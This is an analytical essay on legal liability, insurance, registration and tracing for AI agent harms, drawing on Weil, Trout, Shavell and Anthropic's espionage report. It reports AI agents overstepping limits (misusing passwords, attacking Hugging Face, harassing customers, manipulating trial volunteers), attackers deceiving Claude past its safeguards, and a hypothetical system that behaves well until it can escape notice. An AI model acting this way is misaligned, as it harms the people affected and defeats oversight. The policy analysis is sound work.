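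The prospect of bankruptcy is too weak a deterrent, though some people think it is enough. Managers do try hard to keep their companies alive, and they may also fear for their reputations. But a company that goes bankrupt after a $5 million accident would be no worse off after a $10 billion one, so it has no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Its owners may even keep its assets low on purpose, for instance by running the agent through a small subsidiary.

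### Punitive damages for disasters that didn't happen

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that nobody could compensate. He proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident. A court would compensate the victims for their losses and, if the accident could easily have been much worse, also award them punitive damages.

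In Weil's example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Nobody at the company wanted this, but when the company decided to use the system, it couldn't have been sure that the system wouldn't fail in a much worse way. Weil would make the company pay for risking those worse failures.

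The extra award should equal the expected yearly harm from the catastrophe divided by the yearly chance of the smaller accident. Suppose the software company's agent also has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a smaller accident, a bad update that costs customers $1 million. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 million a year, so the extra award must be $1 million divided by 0.01, or $100 million. A company that could pay this would expect to lose $1 million a year because of the catastrophic risk, the same as the expected harm it imposes on everyone else.

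The software company can't pay $100 million, but the proposal would still give it more reason to be careful. Suppose testing halves the chance of both accidents. Under ordinary strict liability, testing saves the company $5,250 a year, nearly all of it from the smaller accident. With the extra award, the smaller accident would cost the company everything it owns, so testing would save it $25,250 a year. That is still less than the $100,000 that testing costs. But a similar company would need only about $20 million in assets for testing to be worth paying for, compared with $1.9 billion without the award. Weil's proposal therefore largely solves the judgment-proof problem for medium-sized operators, but not for small ones.

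American law is a long way from allowing such awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, so a company that was only careless usually doesn't have to pay them. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be acceptable. The award in the software example is a hundred times the loss. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, acknowledges that there is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened.

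Weil doesn't expect judges to make these changes on their own. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he notes that two much better-known scholars, including Shavell, had already argued for basing punitive damages on deterrence, and that courts hadn't followed them. He puts more hope in state legislatures, which can drop the requirement of recklessness. A statute would also give companies advance notice, which might satisfy the Supreme Court.

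The award would also be hard to calculate. If the true chance of the $10 billion accident is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the right award is $10 million rather than $100 million, and no jury could tell which chance was right. Weil replies that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. He adds that a regulator would have to estimate the same risk and also know how to reduce it. His point about regulators is good, but the one about averages is weaker because there have been no such cases, so companies have no average to go by. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks the signal from such awards would be so noisy that companies might get more for their money from good lawyers than from safety work.

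A company might also prevent the small accident without reducing the risk of the large one. The software company could have someone check only the updates in which small errors usually appear. Weil therefore wants the size of the award to depend on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. This test is right in principle, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity.

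If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, pointed out that AI companies already have a reason to avoid such a disaster, since it would be very bad for them too. Weil answers that this reason is far too weak. He imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company can expect to gain $50 billion. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected loss to the world is $80 billion, even leaving out future generations. The gamble is bad for the world, but a selfish company would probably take it. Punitive damages could discourage it because the company would have to pay them after a smaller accident, when courts could still enforce them.

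### What insurance adds

An insurer could pay the $101 million that the software company would owe after the smaller accident. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be 1 percent of that, or $1.01 million a year. The company would then pay the whole expected cost of both accidents as a yearly bill, which is much harder to ignore than a remote chance of bankruptcy. If the insurer halved the premium for companies that tested their updates, the company would spend the $100,000 on testing to save $505,000 a year.

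The software company wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. Shavell explains why with the example of a person who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. If the person buys full cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. The software company would pay $1.01 million a year to protect $5 million, so the law would have to make cover compulsory.

Weil wants the law to require companies that train or deploy advanced AI to carry liability insurance, with the amount depending on how dangerous the system could be. He argues that this also addresses the worry that liability won't deter AI company leaders who don't believe in catastrophic risks, because they would have to persuade an insurer, whose business depends on not underestimating risks.

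Shavell (2005) describes two drawbacks of compulsory cover in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Cover makes companies more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are. Otherwise, the insurer has to charge careful and careless companies the same, and the insured company no longer has its own assets at stake. The software company might then take even less care than it would without insurance. Compulsory cover may also keep out companies that ought to be running an agent, because the agent's benefits may not be financial, or may arrive only after the premium is due. For both reasons, it may be best to require cover for less than the full harm.

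A lot therefore depends on whether insurers can judge how well a company manages its agents. They can't learn much from a yearly questionnaire, since the company may change the model, the permissions and the number of agents between renewals. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test the agents themselves, much as companies hire hackers to test a network, and to repeat the tests as the agents change. Insurers would then base premiums on the results and on how much the company uses AI, instead of waiting years for claims data that would by then be out of date.

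Insurers have done something similar before. After premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began pooling claims records and looking for the causes of accidents. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts consider the project a major cause. However, insurers of company directors had just as much money at stake and made little effort to monitor their customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI and sells a safety standard for agents, so he has an interest in the more hopeful precedent.

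Insurance might not work well for Weil's punitive damages either, because California and some other states don't allow insurers to cover them. In those states, the software company's policy would pay for the $1 million loss but not the $100 million award. A legislature that adopted the proposal would have to change this rule too.

### AI insurance in 2026

Most companies that run AI agents have some insurance, but often neither they nor their insurers know whether it covers the agents. As of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to the risks of AI agents was in ordinary policies that never mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers call this silent cover. The premiums don't reflect the risk from agents, so a company pays the same whether it runs one agent or a thousand, and the premium gives it no reason to limit them.

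Insurers are now removing this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, prepared clauses that, from January 2026, let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have also filed exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such exclusions so far. An exclusion makes clear who bears the loss, but it also makes more operators judgment-proof. If the wholesaler's policy excludes AI, its supplier can collect only what the wholesaler owns.

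A few specialist insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The largest policies pay up to $50 million, which is half a percent of the loss in the software example. If the company bought one, it and its insurer would together lose $55 million in the accident, instead of the $5 million the company would lose without insurance. Testing would then be worth $2,750 a year to the two of them, rather than $250.

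The limits are so low partly because many AI accidents could happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the accidents are independent, the insurer will pay about ten claims a year and hardly ever more than twenty, so it needs only a modest reserve. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and every loss comes from a single fault in it. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Its average cost is still $10 million a year, but it needs $1 billion available, and the premium has to cover the cost of holding that money.

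The real market is closer to the second case than insurers would like, because three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of business use. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from faults in these models for now. This makes sense for the insurer but leaves the operator with a large gap in cover. The wholesaler would be covered if it gave its agent the wrong permissions, but not if the model tended to misuse passwords, which the wholesaler can do much less about. After the loss of PocketOS's database, the insurer and the operator could have argued for years about which of these caused it.

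Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, tests and standards. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. For comparison, they put American losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at roughly $150 billion and those from the covid pandemic at $20 trillion, both in 2026 dollars. After the 2001 attacks, insurers suddenly stopped covering terrorism, which held up large building projects and kept airliners on the ground until the government stepped in.

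### The nuclear model

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. An accident might cost more than any utility or insurer could pay, and utilities refused to build reactors without protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made private insurance compulsory, added a government guarantee on top, and capped the total. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how this gave victims a predictable source of compensation without exposing any one insurer to the whole loss. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with contributions from the industry, and the layers now work roughly like this:

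| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The first $500 million | The private insurer of the plant where the accident happened |
| The rest, up to a total of about $16 billion | The owners of all large American reactors, who each owe a share after the accident |
| Anything above that | Nobody automatically, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation |

The shared layer gives every owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings until the institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator. The chief executive lost his job as a result. A single pool of insurers covers harm to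 the public, so it can pay for inspections and research that no competitor will copy.

Trout proposes a similar system for the most advanced AI, although he would place the liability on developers rather than operators. He defends the cap by arguing that a company's liability is already limited to what it can pay, so a legal cap above that amount, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, puts more money at stake. His argument holds for the software company. If the law capped its liability at $3 billion and made it insure that amount, testing would reduce its premium by $150,000 a year, and it would adopt the testing even though the cap is far below the $10 billion loss.

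Weil objects that the nuclear model makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to prevent accidents. Regulators know which rules keep reactors safe, so reactor owners don't need liability to make them careful, but nobody can write such rules for advanced AI. His objection is strongest for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which would have much less to fear from liability capped at $3 billion than from unlimited liability.

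The price operators pay also matters. For years, the government charged nuclear plants for its guarantee according to their maximum power output, so the fee gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once it was built. Trout proposes that the government guarantee AI developers in return for a fee on each new model, set by surveying experts about the risk. The survey would reward answers that are more common than the other experts predicted, a method meant to encourage honesty. He concedes that governments can't pay for human extinction either, though a fee collected beforehand would make dangerous models more expensive to build.

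Nuclear power is easier to insure than AI in several ways. The United States has fewer than a hundred large reactors, all in known places, and inspectors can visit every one. It may soon have millions of AI agents, run by companies that start and stop them at will. A nuclear accident is also easy to recognise, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that insurers and victims may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". The experts at the Congressional panel that Keith covered discussed compulsory AI insurance on the nuclear model, and noted that the technology changes too fast for insurers to set prices easily. A shared layer might work for the few companies that train the most advanced models, but would be far harder to organise among everyone who runs an agent.

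### Whether small accidents come before large ones

Sceptics doubt that any of this is necessary. No AI accident has come close to costing $10 billion, and no data support the software example's figure of 1 in 10,000. If the true figure were 1 in 10 million, the expected loss would be $1,000 a year, and spending $100,000 to halve it would be absurd. Multiplying the cost of a large enough disaster by a guessed probability can justify almost any precaution.

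This objection is serious for precise calculations about human extinction, but much less convincing for losses in the billions. CrowdStrike's update caused losses on that scale without any AI, and companies are giving agents the power to publish updates. Good records at individual companies don't show that the overall risk is low, either. If 10,000 companies each ran an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, almost all of them could go decades without one, yet there would be one catastrophe a year on average.

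A better argument for the sceptics is that people learn from small accidents before large ones happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to redesign or abandon systems that fail at minor jobs long before trusting them with major ones. Some evidence supports this. Railway changed how it handled deletions a week after PocketOS lost its database, and the nuclear industry became much safer after Three Mile Island. Trout and colleagues also report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Use of AI more than quadrupled each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. They warn that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

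But accidents can become rarer and still do more harm in total. A hundred accidents a year that cost $10,000 each add up to $1 million. If improvements cut the number to twenty, but more powerful agents add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion loss, the expected harm rises to $10.2 million a year. Trout and colleagues see early signs of larger losses. The best-known case from 2022 was Air Canada's chatbot, which cost the airline less than a thousand dollars. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was in court with Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Two cases are weak evidence, but one would expect larger losses as AI systems are given more important work.

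Losses can also increase sharply without a new kind of failure. An agent that uses any password it finds may do little damage at a wholesaler but a great deal at an electricity company. A model update can introduce the same fault for thousands of customers on the same day, before anyone has had a small accident to learn from. And people don't always act on warnings, as OpenAI's staff showed in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

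The most worrying possibility is an AI system that behaves well until it is capable enough to get away with behaving badly. There might then be no small accidents. Weil accepts that this would defeat his proposal, which works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company can insure, but if there are only ten, the limit is ten times that sum. He thinks some small accidents are likely, because a badly behaved system might try to seize control too early or might not care about being caught once it had reached its goal. If small accidents turn out to be rare, he would consider having the government approve systems before release.

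Small accidents serve as warnings only if other people hear about them, and very large awards give companies a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic told the public about three break-ins that its victims might never have noticed. A company that expected to pay $100 million for each might not have looked for them. Trout and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous reporting system for the rest, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. A fine for hiding an accident wouldn't worry the software company, since it would lose its $5 million whether it reported the accident or somebody else found out. Its managers might worry more about prison, and Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies for people who can't pay.

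## Deliberate misuse and operators who cannot be reached

Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if the police can find and arrest them. Someone who uses an AI agent to commit a crime will try to prevent that.

The wholesaler never wanted to damage its supplier's records. It has an office, a bank account and customers it wants to keep, so it can't easily disappear when its agent does something wrong. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, distinguish benign operators like this from malicious ones, who run an agent to cause harm. In one of their examples, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing customers. In another, a swindler's agent conducts romance scams with hundreds of victims. The company will probably stop its agent once it has to pay for the harassment, but the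 swindler intends the harm and has planned from the start not to pay.

### Why damages rarely deter criminals and hostile states

A wrongdoer who thinks only of profit will compare the gain, *g*, with the expected sanction, which is the probability of being held to account, *q*, times the size of the sanction, *S*. The threat of a sanction deters the wrongdoer if *q* × *S* is greater than *g*.

For a careless operator, *g* is only the cost of the precaution it skipped, such as the freight company's $12,000 approval step. For a criminal, *g* is whatever the crime brings in. Suppose the swindler's agent takes $200,000 from its victims, and there is a 5 percent chance that a court makes the swindler pay it back, so the expected sanction is $10,000. To deter the swindler, the court would have to award more than $4 million. Courts can add punitive damages for deliberate wrongdoing, but a swindler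 with few assets couldn't pay them.

Ordinary damages would be a weak threat even if the victims were certain to win. The swindler would give back the $200,000 and be no worse off than before the scam, apart from the wasted effort. Any chance of escape then makes the scam profitable. Prison can leave the swindler much worse off, but its threat also depends on *q*, which is very low for a person who is anonymous or lives in a country that won't cooperate. A hostile state can usually claim immunity from lawsuits in another country's courts, and it may value stolen secrets far more than any sum a court could award.

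Some operators who do harm on purpose are still easy to reach. If a large company told its agent to break into a competitor's network, the competitor could sue under anti-hacking law, and the instruction would prove the intent that is missing when an invoice agent enters a portal by accident. Liability should work better here than for accidents. It fails against deliberate harm when the operator cannot be reached or has no money, which is common among criminals but not universal.

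### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group had used the agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

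The group had deceived Claude to get around its safeguards, but the agent then did the job the group wanted. Under Ferguson's test, the person who gives a tool its instructions is responsible, so the group is clearly responsible here. That is of little use to a chemical company that wants compensation, because it would have to identify the group's members and collect money from them or from the state behind them.

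The group depended on Anthropic's servers, so the company could act without winning a lawsuit. Over ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This was too late for the organisations the group had already breached, and the group could have moved to another company's model. Anthropic also sees only how people use Claude, so its report is weak evidence of how common such campaigns are.

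Malicious operators have good reasons to use hosted models, which run on a provider's computers. The strongest models are usually hosted, and renting a model is much easier than running one. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. As long as attackers use hosted models, the provider can close their accounts and search its records.

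### How an operator can disappear

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer has no such account, but gives up some capability. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

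The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as the leading closed models from February. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests, and nobody was defending the simulated networks. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

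Even so, Opus 4.5 came out two months after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. If the test results carry over to real networks, a similar group could now use an open model about as capable as a Claude model newer than any the original attackers had in September 2025, and Anthropic would see none of that use.

Victims might still try to hold someone earlier in the supply chain liable. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model, a hobbyist retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests, a third person builds the altered model into an agent, and a fourth, the operator, uses the agent to rob a bank's customers. If the bank can't find the operator, it could try suing the hobbyist, especially if the hobbyist had advertised the model to criminals. The laboratory is much easier to find, but it will say that it published a general-purpose model with safeguards that strangers removed. Harvard Magazine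 suggests that a creator could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts map what developers, fine-tuners (people who retrain an existing model), deployers and users each contributed to a harm, and divide responsibility among them. This would be fairer than holding only the laboratory responsible, but the court would need a record of who changed what. People who alter an open-weight model at home rarely have a reason to keep such a record. Use of an open-weight model can still be traced if the operator rents it from a hosting company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI, which links each use to an account.

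Records can also lead to the wrong person. If a criminal steals the wholesaler's login for a hosted model, the provider's logs will show the wholesaler's account. The criminal set the task and is therefore the operator, but the wholesaler might be liable for negligence if it left the login in a public file or ignored a bill ten times the usual size. The provider might be liable if it missed equally obvious signs. If someone steals the model itself, the result is much like an open-weight release without the developer's consent. A victim could accuse the developer of poor security, but would have to prove that the attacker used the stolen copy and that reasonable precautions would have stopped the theft.

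Agents can also start other agents. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. No agent can be a defendant. The user can say the request was lawful and that nobody could have supervised what followed, while the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

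In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay propose attributing the agents' conduct to a person or company. This should work when the chain of agents is short and the records are good. Whoever started the first agent chose to let it create more, and probably paid for the computing the agents used. But if there are thousands of agents and no logs, a victim might never find out who started the first one.

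An agent may also keep running after its operator has forgotten about it. Suppose the wholesaler goes out of business with six months left on a prepaid cloud account, and its invoice agent keeps logging in to suppliers' portals. Leaving the agent on was careless, but the company no longer exists and may have no money left to pay damages. The cloud provider can switch the agent off, and a victim could reasonably blame the provider for harm that occurs after somebody has warned it. The wholesaler could have prevented this by setting the agent's passwords to expire.

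### Dogs with owners and wolves without them

Weinstock, one of the three Harvard researchers who compare AI systems to dogs, calls a forgotten agent the equivalent of a stray. Their framework sorts agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) gives his examples.

| | Has a clear owner | Has no clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
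| More dangerous | Pit bull: an AI system used by an army | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

Access to money makes an agent more dangerous, so an operator can move it from the less dangerous row to the more dangerous one without changing the model. Agents classed as Pomeranians need little more than ordinary liability, while the owners of those classed as pit bulls have to train and restrain them. Foxes are a nuisance that people can mostly tolerate. The Harvard researchers want rules that keep wolves away from anything dangerous.

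The framework helps show where operator liability fails, but it combines the question of whether an operator can control an agent with the question of whether a victim can reach the operator. Weinstock defines domestication as an agent's relationship to a responsible party "or how much you can control" it. The agents in the espionage campaign did what their operators wanted, yet no victim could realistically sue those operators. OpenAI's agents ignored their limits when they attacked Hugging Face, but their operator was rich and easy to find. Harvard Magazine presents that attack as one version of the wolf scenario, although for liability purposes the agents had an obvious owner. Better training might have helped with OpenAI's agents, but it would not help a victim find the espionage group.

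Calling an agent ownerless too quickly is also dangerous, because a person who set an agent loose on crypto wallets would benefit if investigators decided it had no owner and stopped looking for one.

For agents that really have no owner, Weinstock suggests a legal status like a corporation's, so that victims could sue the agent itself. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan disagrees in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders who could legally be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Legal personhood alone would let victims sue an AI agent, but the agent would have no representative or assets, and the court would have no way to stop it. Her objection seems right, because a victim who won such a case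 would have nothing to collect.

Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines, from agency law to strict liability, and finds that all fail when nobody can identify the developer or deployer. She proposes that AI agents be registered and identifiable, as ships, aircraft and drones must be. Her scheme also includes proof that someone can pay for harm, records covering each agent's whole lifecycle, and a way to suspend it.

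### Tracing an agent to its operator

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed giving agents unique identifiers that would connect an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Knowing the model isn't enough to identify the agent because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, two agents built from the same release share the same fingerprint of the model's weights. An internet address isn't reliable either, because it can change and several people may share it.

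In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare the solution to a licence plate, which anyone on the street can read but only a registry can connect to a driver. They call the connection between an agent and a person or company "identity binding", and stress that the identity need not be public. An identifier could also link an agent to any agents it creates, which would help with Mukherjee and Chang's market report.

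Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed version, designed by participants at a workshop in August 2026. It would work like this for the wholesaler:

1. The wholesaler registers its invoice agent with an independent registry and proves who it is.
2. The registry issues a pseudonymous identifier, which reveals nothing about the wholesaler by itself.
3. A supplier's portal can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for more, such as what the wholesaler has authorised the agent to do.
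4. If the agent damages the portal, the supplier can use legal process to learn the wholesaler's name.

Companies could start doing this without a new law. The requirements could be stricter for riskier acts, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. But the registry would have to handle agents that split, merge or copy themselves, and some might exist for only 20 milliseconds. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes modelling registration on corporate law. Limited liability would be the reward for registering, and courts could remove that protection as a backstop.

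A criminal will either not register an agent or use a stolen identifier. Registration therefore restrains criminals only if banks, shops and other services refuse unregistered agents. Chan and colleagues warn that refusing them is difficult for a service that also deals with ordinary software, which has no such identifiers. An agent that passes for a person could also avoid the check. Registration would most help the victims of careless operators, because those operators have no particular reason to cheat.

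Logs may be more useful against malicious operators. After an attack, the victim knows what the agent did and the model's provider knows which account was using the model, but neither can easily connect the two. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place a distinctive piece of text where a suspicious agent will read it. The text could be an unusual reference number in a support message. When the agent passes the text to its model, it enters the provider's logs. The authorised body then asks the provider to search its logs from a short period for the text to find the account.

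In the researchers' tests, this method worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to evade it. A cautious criminal might filter out anything that looks like a marker, so they also developed markers based on the meaning of content the agent needs to do its job. They report that these held up well against evasion, though real criminals may try things the researchers didn't. The method requires an agent that is still active and a provider that keeps logs. It can't trace an open-weight model running on a private computer, and if the account is stolen, it identifies the account's owner instead of the thief.

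Logs from different companies also have to be compatible. Srinivasan notes that NIST, the American standards institute, made agent identity a research priority in February 2026, and that the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording what agents do. These formats would help a court follow a job from one company's agent to another's if the companies used them.

### Making gatekeepers responsible

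If the law can't reach a wrongdoer, it can put pressure on the companies the wrongdoer relies on. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave this idea its standard name, gatekeeper liability, which he defined as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. For example, accountants can stop a fraud by refusing to approve false accounts, even if they didn't plan it and gain little from it. An accountant who might have to pay for the fraud has a reason to look more closely. Kraakman treated gatekeeper liability as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers, with practical problems and costs of its own.

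A company that hosts a model is an obvious gatekeeper for AI agents because it can close an account. Cloud companies can also refuse to rent out computers, and banks can refuse payments. But refusing service stops a wrongdoer only if the wrongdoer can't get the same help elsewhere. Making Anthropic liable for the espionage campaign would have given it a reason to look for groups like the one responsible sooner, but might also have sent the next group to an open-weight model.

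The gatekeeper also has to recognise misconduct, and an attacker's work can look a lot like a security team's. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers who do security work, of whom 100 are criminals. If its checks catch 90 percent of the criminals and wrongly flag 2 percent of the honest customers, it will flag 90 criminals and 1,998 honest people, or about 22 honest people for each criminal. A provider that had to pay for every crime it missed might ban everyone it flagged. Dean Ball, author of Hyperdimensional, opposes making developers liable for their customers' misuse.

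A gentler option is a duty to report suspicions, which Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed for lawyers and other corporate gatekeepers, based on the rules against money laundering. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that gatekeepers would satisfy the duty by telling regulators what they suspect, without having to stop the client. The duty would add to existing liability. An AI provider could then report the 2,088 flagged customers instead of banning them, though the regulator would need staff to read the reports.

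Several gatekeepers may each see only part of a crime. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud, criticises earlier theory for assuming that each transaction has only one gatekeeper or that several act independently. With an AI agent, the model provider sees requests to the model but not what the agent does with the answers, while the bank sees only payments. Each may assume that another company is checking the customer, so making them all vaguely responsible could make them less careful than giving each a specific duty.

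Checking customers' identities is one such job. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies renting out very large amounts of computing power verify each customer and its real owners, keep records and report high-risk cases. The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and proposals, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025.

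These checks make sense for finding people who train large models, but misusing an existing model takes far less computing. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A scheme designed to find very large customers would not detect spending this small.

Model providers could also check more of their customers. If Anthropic had verified its customers' identities before the export controls of June 2026, it might not have had to shut out everybody. But it would have had to collect identity documents from many customers who had done nothing wrong.

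### The costs to privacy and open research

Any system that can trace a criminal can also trace a whistleblower. Chan and colleagues say less anonymity could discourage whistleblowing and the expression of unusual ideas. Attackers could use leaked registry data to learn which agents have access to money and which websites they visit, and then target those agents. Hadfield and colleagues want registries to collect little data and neutral third parties to hold the sensitive parts. They also admit that identity checks could annoy people who have to keep proving they aren't AI agents.

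Requiring identification is easier to justify for an agent that moves large sums than for one that reads public web pages. A rule that required it for every agent would mostly burden harmless uses, and criminals would be the most likely to ignore the rule.

Restricting open-weight models would close the largest gap in reaching operators, but it would also take away many benefits. AISI says that people can run these models privately, adapt them, and rely on them without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw them. Some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to model weights. However, once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards.

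Open models can also help defenders. Anthropic argues that the abilities attackers want are just as important for defence, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the espionage campaign. Anthropic was defending hosted models, but its reasoning arguably extends to open ones. A hospital could use an open model to look for flaws in its network without sending network details to another company. It could also keep using the model through an episode like that of June 2026, when hospitals that relied on Mythos or Fable would have lost access overnight.

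This is a strong case for publishing models whose abilities attackers can already get elsewhere. The case is weaker for a model much better at attacks than any earlier open one, because attackers can use the model the day it is published, while a hospital may take months to fix the flaws the model finds. The gap of four to seven months that AISI measured gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to prepare, but the hospital benefits only if it or its software suppliers find and fix the flaws in that time.

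## Developer liability and safety rules as supplements or replacements

An operator that has disappeared or gone bankrupt can't compensate anyone, but the company that trained its model is usually still there and may have plenty of money. It is unsettled whether that company should have to pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unclear whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

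Lawmakers could make the developer liable for harm, divide liability between the developer and the operator, or require precautions before anyone is harmed. These options put pressure on different companies, so they lead to different precautions.

### What a developer does if it has to pay

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, mentions that Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, reportedly spent a user's money without permission. ARI points out that the same failed safeguard might have allowed much larger purchases. Only OpenAI could repair the safeguard, and making the company pay for the loss gives it a reason to do so.

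Strict liability would do more than negligence to make a developer delay releasing a model that nobody yet knows how to make safe. As Weil argues, courts in negligence cases would rarely question the decision to release it.

Negligence and strict liability also differ in how much they encourage a developer to look for dangers. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that negligence rules may discourage companies from gathering evidence of danger. Suppose a developer's test finds that its model misuses stray passwords in one run out of fifty. If the developer releases the model anyway, the test report may be the best evidence of its negligence. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it knew, so it might as well find out and fix the problem. But neither rule gives it much reason to publish the result.

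Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he also thought state tort law and the FTC's existing powers could do a good deal without a new statute. He was more worried about criminal hacking law, because prosecutors often have to prove intent.

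If only the developer pays, though, the operator may become careless. The freight company's approval step costs $12,000 a year and prevents $15,000 of expected damage. If the developer has to pay for all the damage, the company saves nothing by adopting the step. The developer could offer the company a $13,000 discount for adopting it, which would leave both better off. But the developer would then have to check that somebody was really reading the requests, which would be hard to do for every customer when there might be a million of them.

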